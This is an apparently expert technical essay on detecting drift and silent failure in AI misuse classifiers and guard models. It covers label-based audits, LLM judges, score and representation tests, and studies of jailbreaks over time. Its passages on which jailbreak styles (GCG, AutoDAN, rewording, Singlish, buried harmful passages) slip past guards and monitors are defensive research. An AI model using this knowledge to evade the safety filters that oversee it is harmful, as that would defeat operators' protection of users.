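For a misuse classifier, whether blocking a request changes its label depends on what the label describes. If it describes whether the request asks for dangerous help, reviewers can judge the request whether or not the filter blocked it. But if it describes whether the system gave dangerous help, every blocked request is a non-case, because the system never answered it. Even a perfect filter would then have a positive predictive value of zero.

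The second definition matters for deciding whether the filter is worth its false alarms. Suppose the main model would have refused 500 of the 600 harmful requests flagged each day on its own. The filter then prevents only 100 harmful answers a day, but the operator can't tell this from the record of blocks.

Developers can run a blocked request again, an option that hospitals lack. The main model can answer it in a closed system, and reviewers can judge whether the answer would have helped someone do harm. This shows only the next answer, not how the user would have continued the conversation. It also produces dangerous material that the company has to secure.

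Releasing a random share of flagged requests would be much harder to defend. If the hypothetical filter let through 1% of them, 6 harmful requests would reach the system each day, or about 2,200 a year. Requests about weapons or serious computer attacks could harm people who never agreed to an experiment, and the operator would learn little that reviewers couldn't learn by reading the blocked requests and running them again. Random release is more reasonable for minor categories, such as mildly rude language, where a mistake does little harm.

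Running a new classifier silently is ethical if the existing one stays active, as in the shadow deployment by Cunningham and colleagues. But it would be reckless to do this with a dangerous model's only safeguard. The random audit is safer than either kind of experiment because reviewers read requests that the filter has already let through, so it exposes nobody to additional harm.

### Reviewers who disagree and rules that change

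Reviewers make mistakes, and even a low error rate can greatly distort the estimates when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a reviewer wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful. In the audit of 10,000 unflagged requests, this adds about 10 false cases to the one real case. The operator would estimate 1,100 misses a day and a sensitivity of 35% instead of 86%.

Subtracting the expected errors works only if the operator knows the error rate very precisely. If the error rate were 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected number of misses would double. Having a second person read every request labeled harmful is more practical, since two people will rarely make the same careless mistake, but they may well agree on a wrong answer when a request is hard to judge.

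Some requests are not clearly harmful or harmless. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 flagged requests are plainly harmful, 300 are plainly harmless and 200 are debatable. A lenient team that calls 50 of the debatable requests harmful will report a positive predictive value of 55%, and a strict team that calls 150 of them harmful will report 65%. If the company replaced one team with the other, the reported value would change by 10 percentage points even though the filter had not changed.

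Operators can check whether reviewers' standards have changed by having the current reviewers relabel a fixed set of old requests at regular intervals. If the share they call harmful changes, so have their standards. When the company changes its policy, relabeling old requests under the new rules shows how much of a jump in the share labeled harmful comes from the new definition of harm.

The definition can also greatly change the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict malicious behavior before it is complete, assumes that about 8% of real user queries are malicious. That is more than 100 times the 0.07% assumed for the hypothetical filter. A policy that includes insults and unethical advice would plausibly cover many more requests than one limited to weapons and hacking.

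### Using an AI judge

Companies have a strong reason to use a language model as a judge because it can label far more requests than people can, but its labels may be more certain than the cases justify. *PreAct-Bench* compared people's and models' estimates of how likely an unfinished sequence of actions was to be malicious. The human estimates were spread fairly evenly between low and high, while most models, including GPT-5.4, gave mostly extreme ones. A filter recalibrated on such labels could become overconfident about debatable requests.

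Judges may also be slow to adopt a new policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges additional information relevant to a safety decision and found that most kept the same verdict on a large majority of cases. They changed their verdicts more often on texts with rarer words, where their prior knowledge was presumably weaker. The experiments did not follow an actual policy change at a company, but they suggest that adding new rules to a judge's instructions may not be enough to change its labels.

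A judge's raw count of missed harmful requests can be badly wrong and still reveal a change. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones, and is run on every request the classifier did not flag. In month one, those 999,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. The judge flags 90 of these and 999 harmless requests, for a total of 1,089. In month nine, the classifier misses 400 harmful requests, and the judge's total rises to 1,359. The increase of 270 is about eight standard errors, so the operator would notice it within a day.

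This works only if the judge's error rates stay constant. A wording that gets past the filter may also get past the judge, especially if the two models were trained on similar data, and the count would then stay flat. An increase in the judge's false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.13% would look much like the real increase in misses. The operator needs some human labels to tell these cases apart.

One approach is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate from a small human-labeled sample and use them to correct its counts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with a statistical model that also limits both rates to a plausible range. The limits make the estimates more stable when human labels are scarce, but they also introduce a small bias.

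### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered estimation combines the two kinds of labels without assuming that the judge is accurate. People label a random sample, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger one. In its basic form, the estimate is

J + (H − K)

where J is the share of the large sample that the judge calls harmful, H is the share of the small sample that people call harmful, and K is the share of the same small sample that the judge calls harmful. The difference H − K measures the judge's bias. Because people label a random sample, J and K are equal on average, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is.

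Suppose a judge labels 12% of 10,000 chatbot answers harmful. On another 500 answers, it labels 11% harmful and people label 8% harmful. The judge's rate on those 500 is 3 percentage points above the human rate, so subtracting 3 points from 12% gives an estimate of 9% for the 10,000 answers.

A judge that makes many mistakes can add more noise than information, so later versions multiply both of the judge's shares by a weight η. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of the 500 answers and misses 1%, the best weight is about 0.6, and the estimate becomes 0.6 × 12% + 8% − 0.6 × 11% = 8.6%. Its standard error is 0.86 percentage points, compared with 1.21 for the human labels alone, which is about the same reduction as doubling the number of human labels.

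*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses this estimate in a test that stays valid however often the operator checks the results. The test's limit on false alarms holds even if the judge is inaccurate. In one experiment, a language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, with one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. The average error exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 530 with human labels alone, at about step 500 with the judge's labels added, and at about step 450 with a stronger judge, GPT-4.1.

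Detection can be slow when there are few human labels. glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistics library, simulates a chatbot with 100 conversations a week, of which people review 20. The share of conversations with invented facts starts at 28% and begins to rise after week 15. Separate weekly tests raise their first alarm in week 10, before anything has changed. The valid monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true share has reached about 55%, even though it is set to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm.

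Prediction-powered estimation helps much less when harm is very rare. Among unflagged requests, the judge that recognizes 90% of harmful requests and mislabels 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful would produce 11 false alarms for every correct detection. Giving its labels the full weight of 1 would make the variance of the estimate about ten times as large as with human labels alone. Even the best weight would reduce the number of human reviews needed by only about 7%. For a large benefit, the judge would need a false positive rate closer to 0.001%.

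The same judge is more useful for choosing which requests people review. Reviewers could check all of the roughly 1,089 unflagged requests that it labels harmful each day and find 90 of the 100 misses. They would also review a random sample of the requests that both the filter and the judge passed. Since only 10 misses remain in that group, this sample can be about one-tenth as large as one drawn from all unflagged requests and give the same precision. The operator can't drop it, because only this sample could reveal a new wording that both models miss.

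## What can be detected from scores alone

An operator has to pay for labels but already has a score for every request. A monitor that uses only the scores can cover all traffic and raise an alarm the same day, but the alarm is hard to interpret.

The simplest monitor of this kind counts flags. By definition,

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The hypothetical misuse classifier flags 600 of 700 harmful requests a day and 400 harmless ones, 1,000 in all. Suppose flags fall to 900 and the false positive rate hasn't changed, so about 500 of the flagged requests are harmful. The classifier's sensitivity may have fallen from 86% to 71%, or the number of harmful requests may have fallen from 700 to about 583. Counting or reviewing the flags can't show which happened, because the results would be about the same in both cases.

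Epidemiologists rearrange the same identity to correct surveys that use an imperfect test:

base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply this estimator to 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94% of infections and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If there had been no false positives among the 32, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if there had been two, it would have been negative.

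The correction is valid only if the test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the new setting. *From case counts to probability sampling* (2026), a simulation of pandemic surveillance, also relies on constant test characteristics. An operator who used the formula to track misuse would therefore have to assume that the filter's sensitivity hadn't changed, which is what the monitor was supposed to check.

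### Comparing scores and representations

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses all the scores, including those below the threshold. For every possible score, it compares the share of old scores at or below that value with the share of recent ones. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 95% of last month's scores and 80% of this week's are at or below 0.3, the statistic is at least 0.15. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to detect changes in a model's inputs and found that statistical tests of this general type worked best when applied to the outputs of an already trained classifier.

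The KS test works as a check on accuracy only if harmful changes alter the distribution of scores and harmless ones mostly don't. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on distributions ignore performance, so they can lead to unnecessary retraining. For example, an increase in chemistry homework questions before exams could trigger an alarm even if the classifier is no less accurate.

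The test can also miss a serious failure. By month nine in the earlier example, 300 additional harmful requests a day get the same score as ordinary harmless ones, so the score distribution is the same as in month one and the KS statistic is zero. Even if all 300 had a distinctive score, the statistic would be at most 0.0003. Detecting a gap that small at the 5% level would take about 40 million requests in each sample.

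Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the classifier's internal representations, or activations, instead of its scores. A formula turns the distance between two requests' representations into a similarity between 0 and 1. The squared MMD is

average similarity among old requests + average similarity among new requests − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. If the first two are 0.5 and the third is 0.3, the result is 0.4.

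Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect a new wording that gets the same scores as harmless requests, but only if the classifier represents the two differently. It also responds to any new topic, dangerous or not.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence or disagreement

Other methods estimate the error rate directly. For a classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe", confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. If the classifier is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But a classifier calibrated on old data may not be calibrated on new data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that estimates based on average confidence tend to be too optimistic after the data shifts.

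*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of a labeled test set, and 5% of its answers on that set have a confidence below 0.7. If 8% of its later answers fall below 0.7, ATC estimates that 8% are wrong. The method assumes that the share of answers below 0.7 still matches the share that are wrong.

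A developer can also estimate the error rate by training the same model twice with different random settings. If the two copies disagree on 8% of new cases, the estimated error rate is 8%. This assumes that the copies' mistakes differ enough that they disagree as often as each one is wrong. Garg and colleagues compared the three methods on new data with known labels. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

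| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from other collections (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Online comments, toxic or not (CivilComments) | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| New varieties of familiar object classes (Nonliving-26) | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best on all three tasks, but its 7-point error on toxic comments, the task closest to a safety classifier's, would hide a large loss of accuracy. All three methods did worst on subgroups missing from the training data, and new forms of misuse would also be missing from a safety classifier's training data.

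Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabeled data without an assumption about what has changed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests look suspicious and half of those are harmful, while the other 900 are all harmless. A filter that flags every suspicious request makes 50 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. If 200 of 1,000 requests later look suspicious, the new error rate depends on how many requests in each group are harmful, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

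| What stayed the same | Harmful requests | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of a suspicious-looking request | 100 | 10% |
| How harmful and harmless requests look | 156 | 4.4% |
| The number of harmful requests | 50 | 15% |

The unlabeled data are identical in all three rows. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed, as in the first row. A new style of attack changes that relation.

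In the month-nine example, ATC would still estimate 500 errors a day because the score distribution hasn't changed, but the real number is 800. Two copies of the classifier trained on the same data would probably both miss the new wording and so agree. A second model trained differently is more likely to catch it. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the monitored model's predictions with those of a general-purpose model, because a model's biases grow when the data shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to try to raise alarms only for shifts that reduce accuracy.

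### Leong's test on four safety classifiers

Leong tested the KS monitor on four safety classifiers. Two of them, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models with 86 million parameters. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are guard models with 8 and 9 billion. In each run, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 prompts of a new kind. There were five kinds:

- harmful prompts reworded by GPT-4o
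- harmful prompts in Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore
- long harmless texts with a harmful passage inside
- prompts from public collections of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules
- harmful prompts with machine-optimized text at the end

The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a sample of the same size from the start of the run. Twenty random repetitions of each combination made 800 runs in total. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching run without a change raised no alarm.

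By that standard, the monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 requests. Across combinations of classifier and shift, the average delay over both window sizes ranged from 24 requests for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, so the failures were false alarms, either before the change or in the matching run.

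Leong stresses that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects lost accuracy. The traffic switched abruptly from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a perfect classifier would set off the alarm, because it would give the harmful prompts high scores. In a smaller test with 22 harmful prompts, DeBERTa wrongly scored most of them as safe, and the monitor of its scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

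With the long texts, the software cut every new prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300. The monitor still detected this shift in 78% to 95% of runs, depending on the classifier.

Real misuse would also make up much less of the traffic. In simulations based on DeBERTa's scores, the new wording had to make up about 20% of requests for the KS monitor with a window of 100 to detect the change 80% of the time. It makes up only 0.03% of the hypothetical traffic. A CUSUM chart, which accumulates small deviations, detected the change at a share of 4% after about 930 requests. However, Leong got conflicting results on how often the chart raises false alarms in realistic traffic.

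False alarms were a problem for the KS monitor too. When Leong mixed in harmless prompts from other sources, such as general chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm limit on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. An operator should therefore set the limit on its own traffic rather than on a benchmark.

MMD on the internal representations detected the change in all 120 runs in which Leong tried it, always after exactly 100 requests, the earliest possible point. It responded the same way to every kind of shift, so it did not indicate how serious a change was.

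### A correction that silently failed

Leong also tested an automatic response to alarms, based on conformal prediction. For each request, the software outputs "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. It is calibrated on old labeled examples so that the output includes the correct label about 90% of the time. The system abstains unless the output is exactly one label.

After an alarm, the software gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. It estimates the weights with a logistic regression that distinguishes old requests from new ones by their internal representations. Each representation has 768 to 4,096 numbers, but there were only 300 old examples, and for three of the four classifiers the regression separated old from new perfectly. It therefore estimated that none of the old examples resembled the new traffic. Practically all of them got the same minimum weight,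 which is equivalent to no correction.

The software reported no failure. The effective sample size, a common check, was 300 out of 300, the maximum, which it reaches when all weights are equal. For Llama Guard on reworded prompts, the output included the correct label only 19% of the time with the correction and 17.5% without it.

Compressing the representations to 32 numbers corrected the weights for both guard models on public jailbreaks. For Llama Guard, this raised the share of outputs that included the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the correction would perform on ordinary traffic.

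### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use labels once, before deployment, to train small probes on a guard model's internal state. The probes predict whether the model's verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. One checks "safe" verdicts for misses, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for false alarms. A CUSUM chart then signals when the probes predict more errors than usual.

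A classifier's internal state contains information that its score lacks. On one dataset, probes of the internal state identified 35% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had missed, while probes that used only its score identified 10%. Missed items tend to have confidently safe scores. An operator that rents a classifier and sees only its score can't use probes of the internal state.

Sandoval and Topcu's monitor detected drift only slightly earlier than a KS test on scores. They gradually added items from a new category of harm until these made up 30% of traffic. Both methods raised an alarm in all 100 runs, the monitor at a median share of 11.5% and the KS test at 13.4%. On 90 streams without drift, the monitor raised 14 false alarms and the KS test raised none. Sandoval and Topcu also adapted ATC to raise alarms, and it raised false alarms on all 90 streams because the share of low-confidence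 answers was 6.1% in the data used to set its limit and 7.3% in the later traffic.

### Empty replies that count as scores

Monitoring a classifier's scores requires the classifier to return real scores. Three reasoning models that Leong used as monitors returned nothing when their output was capped at 16 tokens, because they used all 16 on reasoning. With 500 tokens, the same models returned a score at least 99% of the time and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

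Leong's software scored an empty reply as 1.0, the highest risk. In an early comparison of 31 models, 12 appeared to rate everything as dangerous, largely because of this default. A default of 0 would have let every request with an empty reply pass.

A moderately low token limit can be harder to notice than a very low one. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to return a score half of the time for simple harmless prompts, and 117 for harmful prompts with machine-optimized text attached. With a limit of 80 tokens, it would score almost every simple harmless prompt but only about 13% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so the experiment doesn't show that harmfulness caused the difference. But an operator who tested the limit on simple prompts would think it was high enough. The remedy is to record an empty reply as a failure, count such failures separately and score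 the request again.

### Replaying a fixed test set

An operator can also run the same labeled examples through the filter every day. If the filter is a fixed model without randomness, the scores should stay identical, so any difference means the model or the software around it has changed. This check can catch a faulty update or a new limit on input length, as long as the examples take the same path as real requests. It can't detect new wording in real requests, because the examples never change.

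Medical laboratories use the same method. They regularly measure control samples with a known concentration, but these checks can miss errors in patient results. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian case involving a test for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and kidneys at high doses. The manufacturer recalled the test in May 2016 because it gave patient results that were 15% to 20% too high, yet one laboratory's control samples had looked acceptable. When the researchers later calculated a moving average of 100 patient results, it crossed its limit on March 20, more than two months before the recall.

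The corrected test then gave results about 20% too low. This time the control samples repeatedly fell below their limit, but the laboratory only kept monitoring them because it had taken the limits from another manufacturer's test. The patient average did not reveal the error, because results varied so much between patients that the average would have had to move by about 40% to cross its limit.

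*Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* names two weaknesses of control samples: errors can begin and affect patients between checks, and control material may not behave like real blood. A replayed test set has the first weakness if it runs once a week, and the second if it contains only short, clean prompts. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* restricts patient averages to stable populations, and *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program Integrating K-Means Department Stratification* (2026) identifies mixed patient populations as a critical constraint in large hospitals. Leong's false alarms on mixed traffic have the same cause.

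The laboratory would also change the target for its control samples when a new batch of chemicals gave different results. A company that resets the expected scores on its test set after every model update could hide an error in the same way.

### Which alarms justify buying labels

An alarm justifies labeling requests when it narrows down where the missed ones might be. A drop in daily flags from 1,000 to 900 is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but it could mean that sensitivity fell, leaving 200 misses a day, or that misuse fell, leaving about 83. Telling these apart would take roughly 70,000 random reviews, too many to do each time the flag count changes.

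Suppose instead that a comparison of representations reveals a new group of 2,000 similar requests a day, including the 300 harmful ones in the new wording. Reviewers who label 300 random requests from that group will find about 45 harmful ones. If they labeled 300 random requests from all unflagged traffic, they would most likely find none.

| Alarm | First step | Labels to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed examples get different scores | Find the change in the model or software | None, since the examples already have labels |
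| More empty replies | Raise the token limit and score the requests again | None until the scores are real |
| More disagreement with a second classifier | Replay the test set on both models | A sample of the newly disputed requests |
| A shift in scores or representations | Read a few dozen of the most unusual requests | A sample of the new group, if it could contain misuse |
| Only the flag count changes | Review the flags and check for a change in customers or policy | None beyond the regular random audit |

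Sandoval and Topcu tested a similar routine, in which each alarm led to an audit of 300 labeled items, repeated up to four times if necessary. Retraining the probes on these labels met their standard in 79 of 100 cases, though it improved sensitivity on held-out items in only 44. This small number of labels was enough because the new category already made up at least several percent of traffic when the alarm came.

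They also ran five sequences in which one new category of harm followed another. After each successful repair, the monitor treated the latest mix of traffic as normal. In two sequences, a later category raised no alarm, so nobody labeled anything, and the researchers could not confirm that the change was harmless. An operator therefore needs some random audits that don't depend on an alarm.

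## Drift in misuse classifiers and guard models

Researchers could track EuroSCORE for a decade because hospitals recorded every death after heart surgery. AI companies rarely publish comparable data on their misuse classifiers, so most evidence on how these classifiers change comes from benchmarks, openly available models and a few collections of real conversations.

### Calibration before any drift

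Guard models tend to be poorly calibrated from the start. When Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve datasets in 2024, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Llama Guard and WildGuard gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence, which their accuracy didn't justify.

On prompts designed to get around safety rules, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% but an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a score that high means at least 87% of the decisions were correct. Overconfidence can therefore explain at most 13 points of the ECE. The rest must come from correct decisions made with too little confidence. That underconfidence would do no harm in a filter that only blocks or passes.

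Calibration also depended on which language model had written the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. A company that replaced its chatbot and kept the same guard could immediately see a similar jump. The low ECE on Llama 2's responses doesn't show that the guard classified them well, because its F1 score was also lowest on those responses (44.4%). Llama 2 probably refused more often, which would leave few harmful responses, and ECE gives rare cases little weight.

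Newer guard models are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* compares several on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard is the paper's own model.

| Guard model | Released | Average ECE | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2024 | 9.5% | 2.5% to 26.6% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 2024 | 10.9% | 2.1% to 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 2025 | 12.7% | 3.4% to 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 2025 | 13.8% | 3.2% to 26.9% |
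| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 2026 | 8.8% | 1.9% to 16.0% |

Every model's ECE was at least eight times as high on its worst dataset as on its best. If the mix of traffic shifted from resembling one dataset to resembling another, an unchanged guard's calibration could change a great deal.

The same paper found that a harmful prompt can make a guard more likely to label a harmless response unsafe. The researchers paired the same harmless response with a harmless prompt and with a harmful one, and asked each guard to judge only the response. With the harmful prompt, Qwen3Guard labeled the response unsafe 42 percentage points more often, and Llama Guard 4 did so 13 points more often. A surge in harmful prompts would therefore increase the number of responses flagged as unsafe, even if the chatbot refused every prompt.

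*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared guard models with general-purpose language models doing the same job. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, the four guards had an average ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. If an operator's users moved into a type of harm that the policy didn't cover, the guard would miss more harmful items even though it was working as its developers intended.

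### A detector that went out of date

All of those measurements were taken at a single point in time, but Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, followed a detector over several months. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

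The harmless requests came from real conversations, but the researchers constructed most of the jailbreaks. About 3,000 of them use 76 templates from a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates, favoring those that were popular or gaining votes, and added a harmful request to each. The speed of the drift therefore reflects votes on the website rather than what people sent to a chatbot.

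Retraining almost eliminated the drift, even without new human labels. Each week, the current detector labeled the new requests, and the researchers retrained it on its own labels. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks on average, which matched a detector retrained on human labels for every request. A detector that was never retrained missed 4.2%.

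Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the current version to recognize them. The dataset has about 90 jailbreaks and 460 harmless requests a week, so at its error rates the detector would mislabel about three of more than 2,000 requests a month. Each week's correctly labeled jailbreaks then helped it recognize the next ones.

If the hypothetical misuse classifier trained on its own labels from real traffic, 40% of its examples of harmful requests would be mislabeled, compared with well under 1% in the experiment. The difference is mostly because harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in the experiment's dataset, where one request in six is a jailbreak.

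The method also failed in the experiment when conditions were less favorable. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Setup | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of starting data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of starting data, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
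| One month of starting data, only the final layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the last three rows, the detector would have done better without retraining. A detector that starts with too little data makes more labeling mistakes, and retraining on those labels makes it repeat them. Longer gaps between updates give the jailbreaks more time to change before the detector labels them.

An abrupt change would be worse. The researchers tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of attack absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN, which use software to search for text that makes a model comply. Of the prompts that produced harmful responses, the detector caught only 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN. If such attacks had become common, most of them would have entered the training data as harmless examples.

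Piet and colleagues therefore propose a second monitor that tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a response appears harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request attached to it. The monitor combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and sends these to a small chatbot. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the jailbreak as one that works in general. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, with a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary requests. At that rate it would raise far too many false alarms to label training data for a real filter, but it could select requests for people to review.

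### From Reddit posts to chatbot logs

A classifier can also fail because its developers trained it on a different kind of text from what it sees in deployment. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm content detector built at IBM. Its training data came from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. Zhang and Ren tested it on 20,000 entries from the company's internal logs of conversations with language models.

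| | Reddit test data | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.15% | 99.35% |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 36% |
| Positive predictive value | 98% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Accuracy rose even though the detector became almost useless. The percentages imply that 89 of the 20,000 entries involved self-harm. The detector found 32 of them, missed 57 and raised 74 false alarms. A detector that flagged nothing would have been 99.56% accurate.

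The fall in positive predictive value is mostly a base-rate effect, since the false positive rate improved, but the fall in sensitivity is a separate problem. To test whether machine-written text caused it, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. The detector missed 30% of the paraphrased self-harm posts, up from 4% of the originals, while false positives barely changed. Some of the increase may be due to missing content, because one of the two paraphrases they print omits several sentences, including the writer's statement that he feels alone.

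This was a poor fit from the first day rather than drift. But the paraphrasing test suggests how drift could occur if more users used chatbots to write or edit their messages.

To repair the detector, Zhang and Ren had people check the log entries it flagged. They added the false alarms to the training data as a third category and retrained the detector. The new version missed 6 of the 89 entries and raised 18 false alarms. Its new training examples came from the same logs as the test, so it might do worse on later conversations. The test also excluded every entry the five annotators disagreed on, which probably removed the hardest ones.

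### Does a one-degree change break a classifier?

A classifier that reads a language model's internal numbers can fail when the developer updates the model, even if the traffic stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, claim that very small changes are enough to cause this. They trained a logistic regression to recognize toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent texts. They then altered the embeddings to imitate an update, without retraining the classifier. They report that a change of 2%, a rotation of about 1 degree, reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

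Their formula describes a much larger change. It starts with an embedding z of length 1, adds random noise ε and scales the result back to length 1:

z′ = (z + ε) / |z + ε|

The noise consists of 896 independent random numbers, each with a standard deviation of σ = 0.02, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding z, which has length 1, so it turns z by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. Noise with a total length of 0.02 would turn z by about 1 degree. A typical number in z is about 1/√896 = 0.033, so the noise is more than half as large as the numbers it alters.

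The paper attributes the collapse to a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/(896 × 0.02²) = 2.79, just below the 3 it treats as the limit of reliability. But at 2.79 the noise is only 60% as large as a typical score. Noise of this size would push a typical case across the decision boundary about 5% of the time and, if the scores are bell-shaped, lower the AUC from 0.85 to about 0.80.

The calculation leaves out the classifier's first step, which divides each number by its spread across texts. This magnifies the noise and could increase the damage, so a collapse is plausible after a random turn of 31 degrees. After a turn of 1 degree, the paper's formula gives a ratio of 2,500, so very little should happen.

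Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding the same shift to every embedding and applying the same rotation to all of them. Their formulas imply these angles:

| Change | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random noise for each text | 31° | 77° |
| The same shift for every text | 1° | 9° |
| The same rotation for every text | 2° | 14° |

They report that all three changes reduced the AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest magnitude, and conclude that such classifiers are fundamentally fragile. But applying the same shift to every text's embedding adds the same amount to every score and leaves their order unchanged. Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 then multiplies them by factors that differ by only about half a percent. The AUC should have stayed near 0.85, so an error in the software or its description is a more likely explanation than fragility.

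The paper also says that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text. Its evidence is a comparison between an untuned model with 0.6 billion parameters and a tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference in separability could be due to model size instead.

Two weaker conclusions still hold. First, a classifier can stay confident when it is wrong, because its confidence depends on how far a case is from the decision boundary, and noise doesn't systematically reduce that distance. Second, a constant shift can push most scores across a fixed threshold without changing the AUC. Neither failure is necessarily silent, since an operator who tracked average confidence would easily notice a fall from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of drift in real updates as a critical unknown.

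### Tests on real model updates

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognize unsafe prompts in four base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. He then applied the same probes to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1.

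The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, the activations for individual prompts turned by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, about as much as in Sahoo and colleagues' random noise. Yet the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Real training doesn't add separate noise to each prompt's activations, and much of the change was in directions that don't affect the probes' output. Tsatsos excluded some models trained further by reinforcement learning because they had turned by only about 1 degree.

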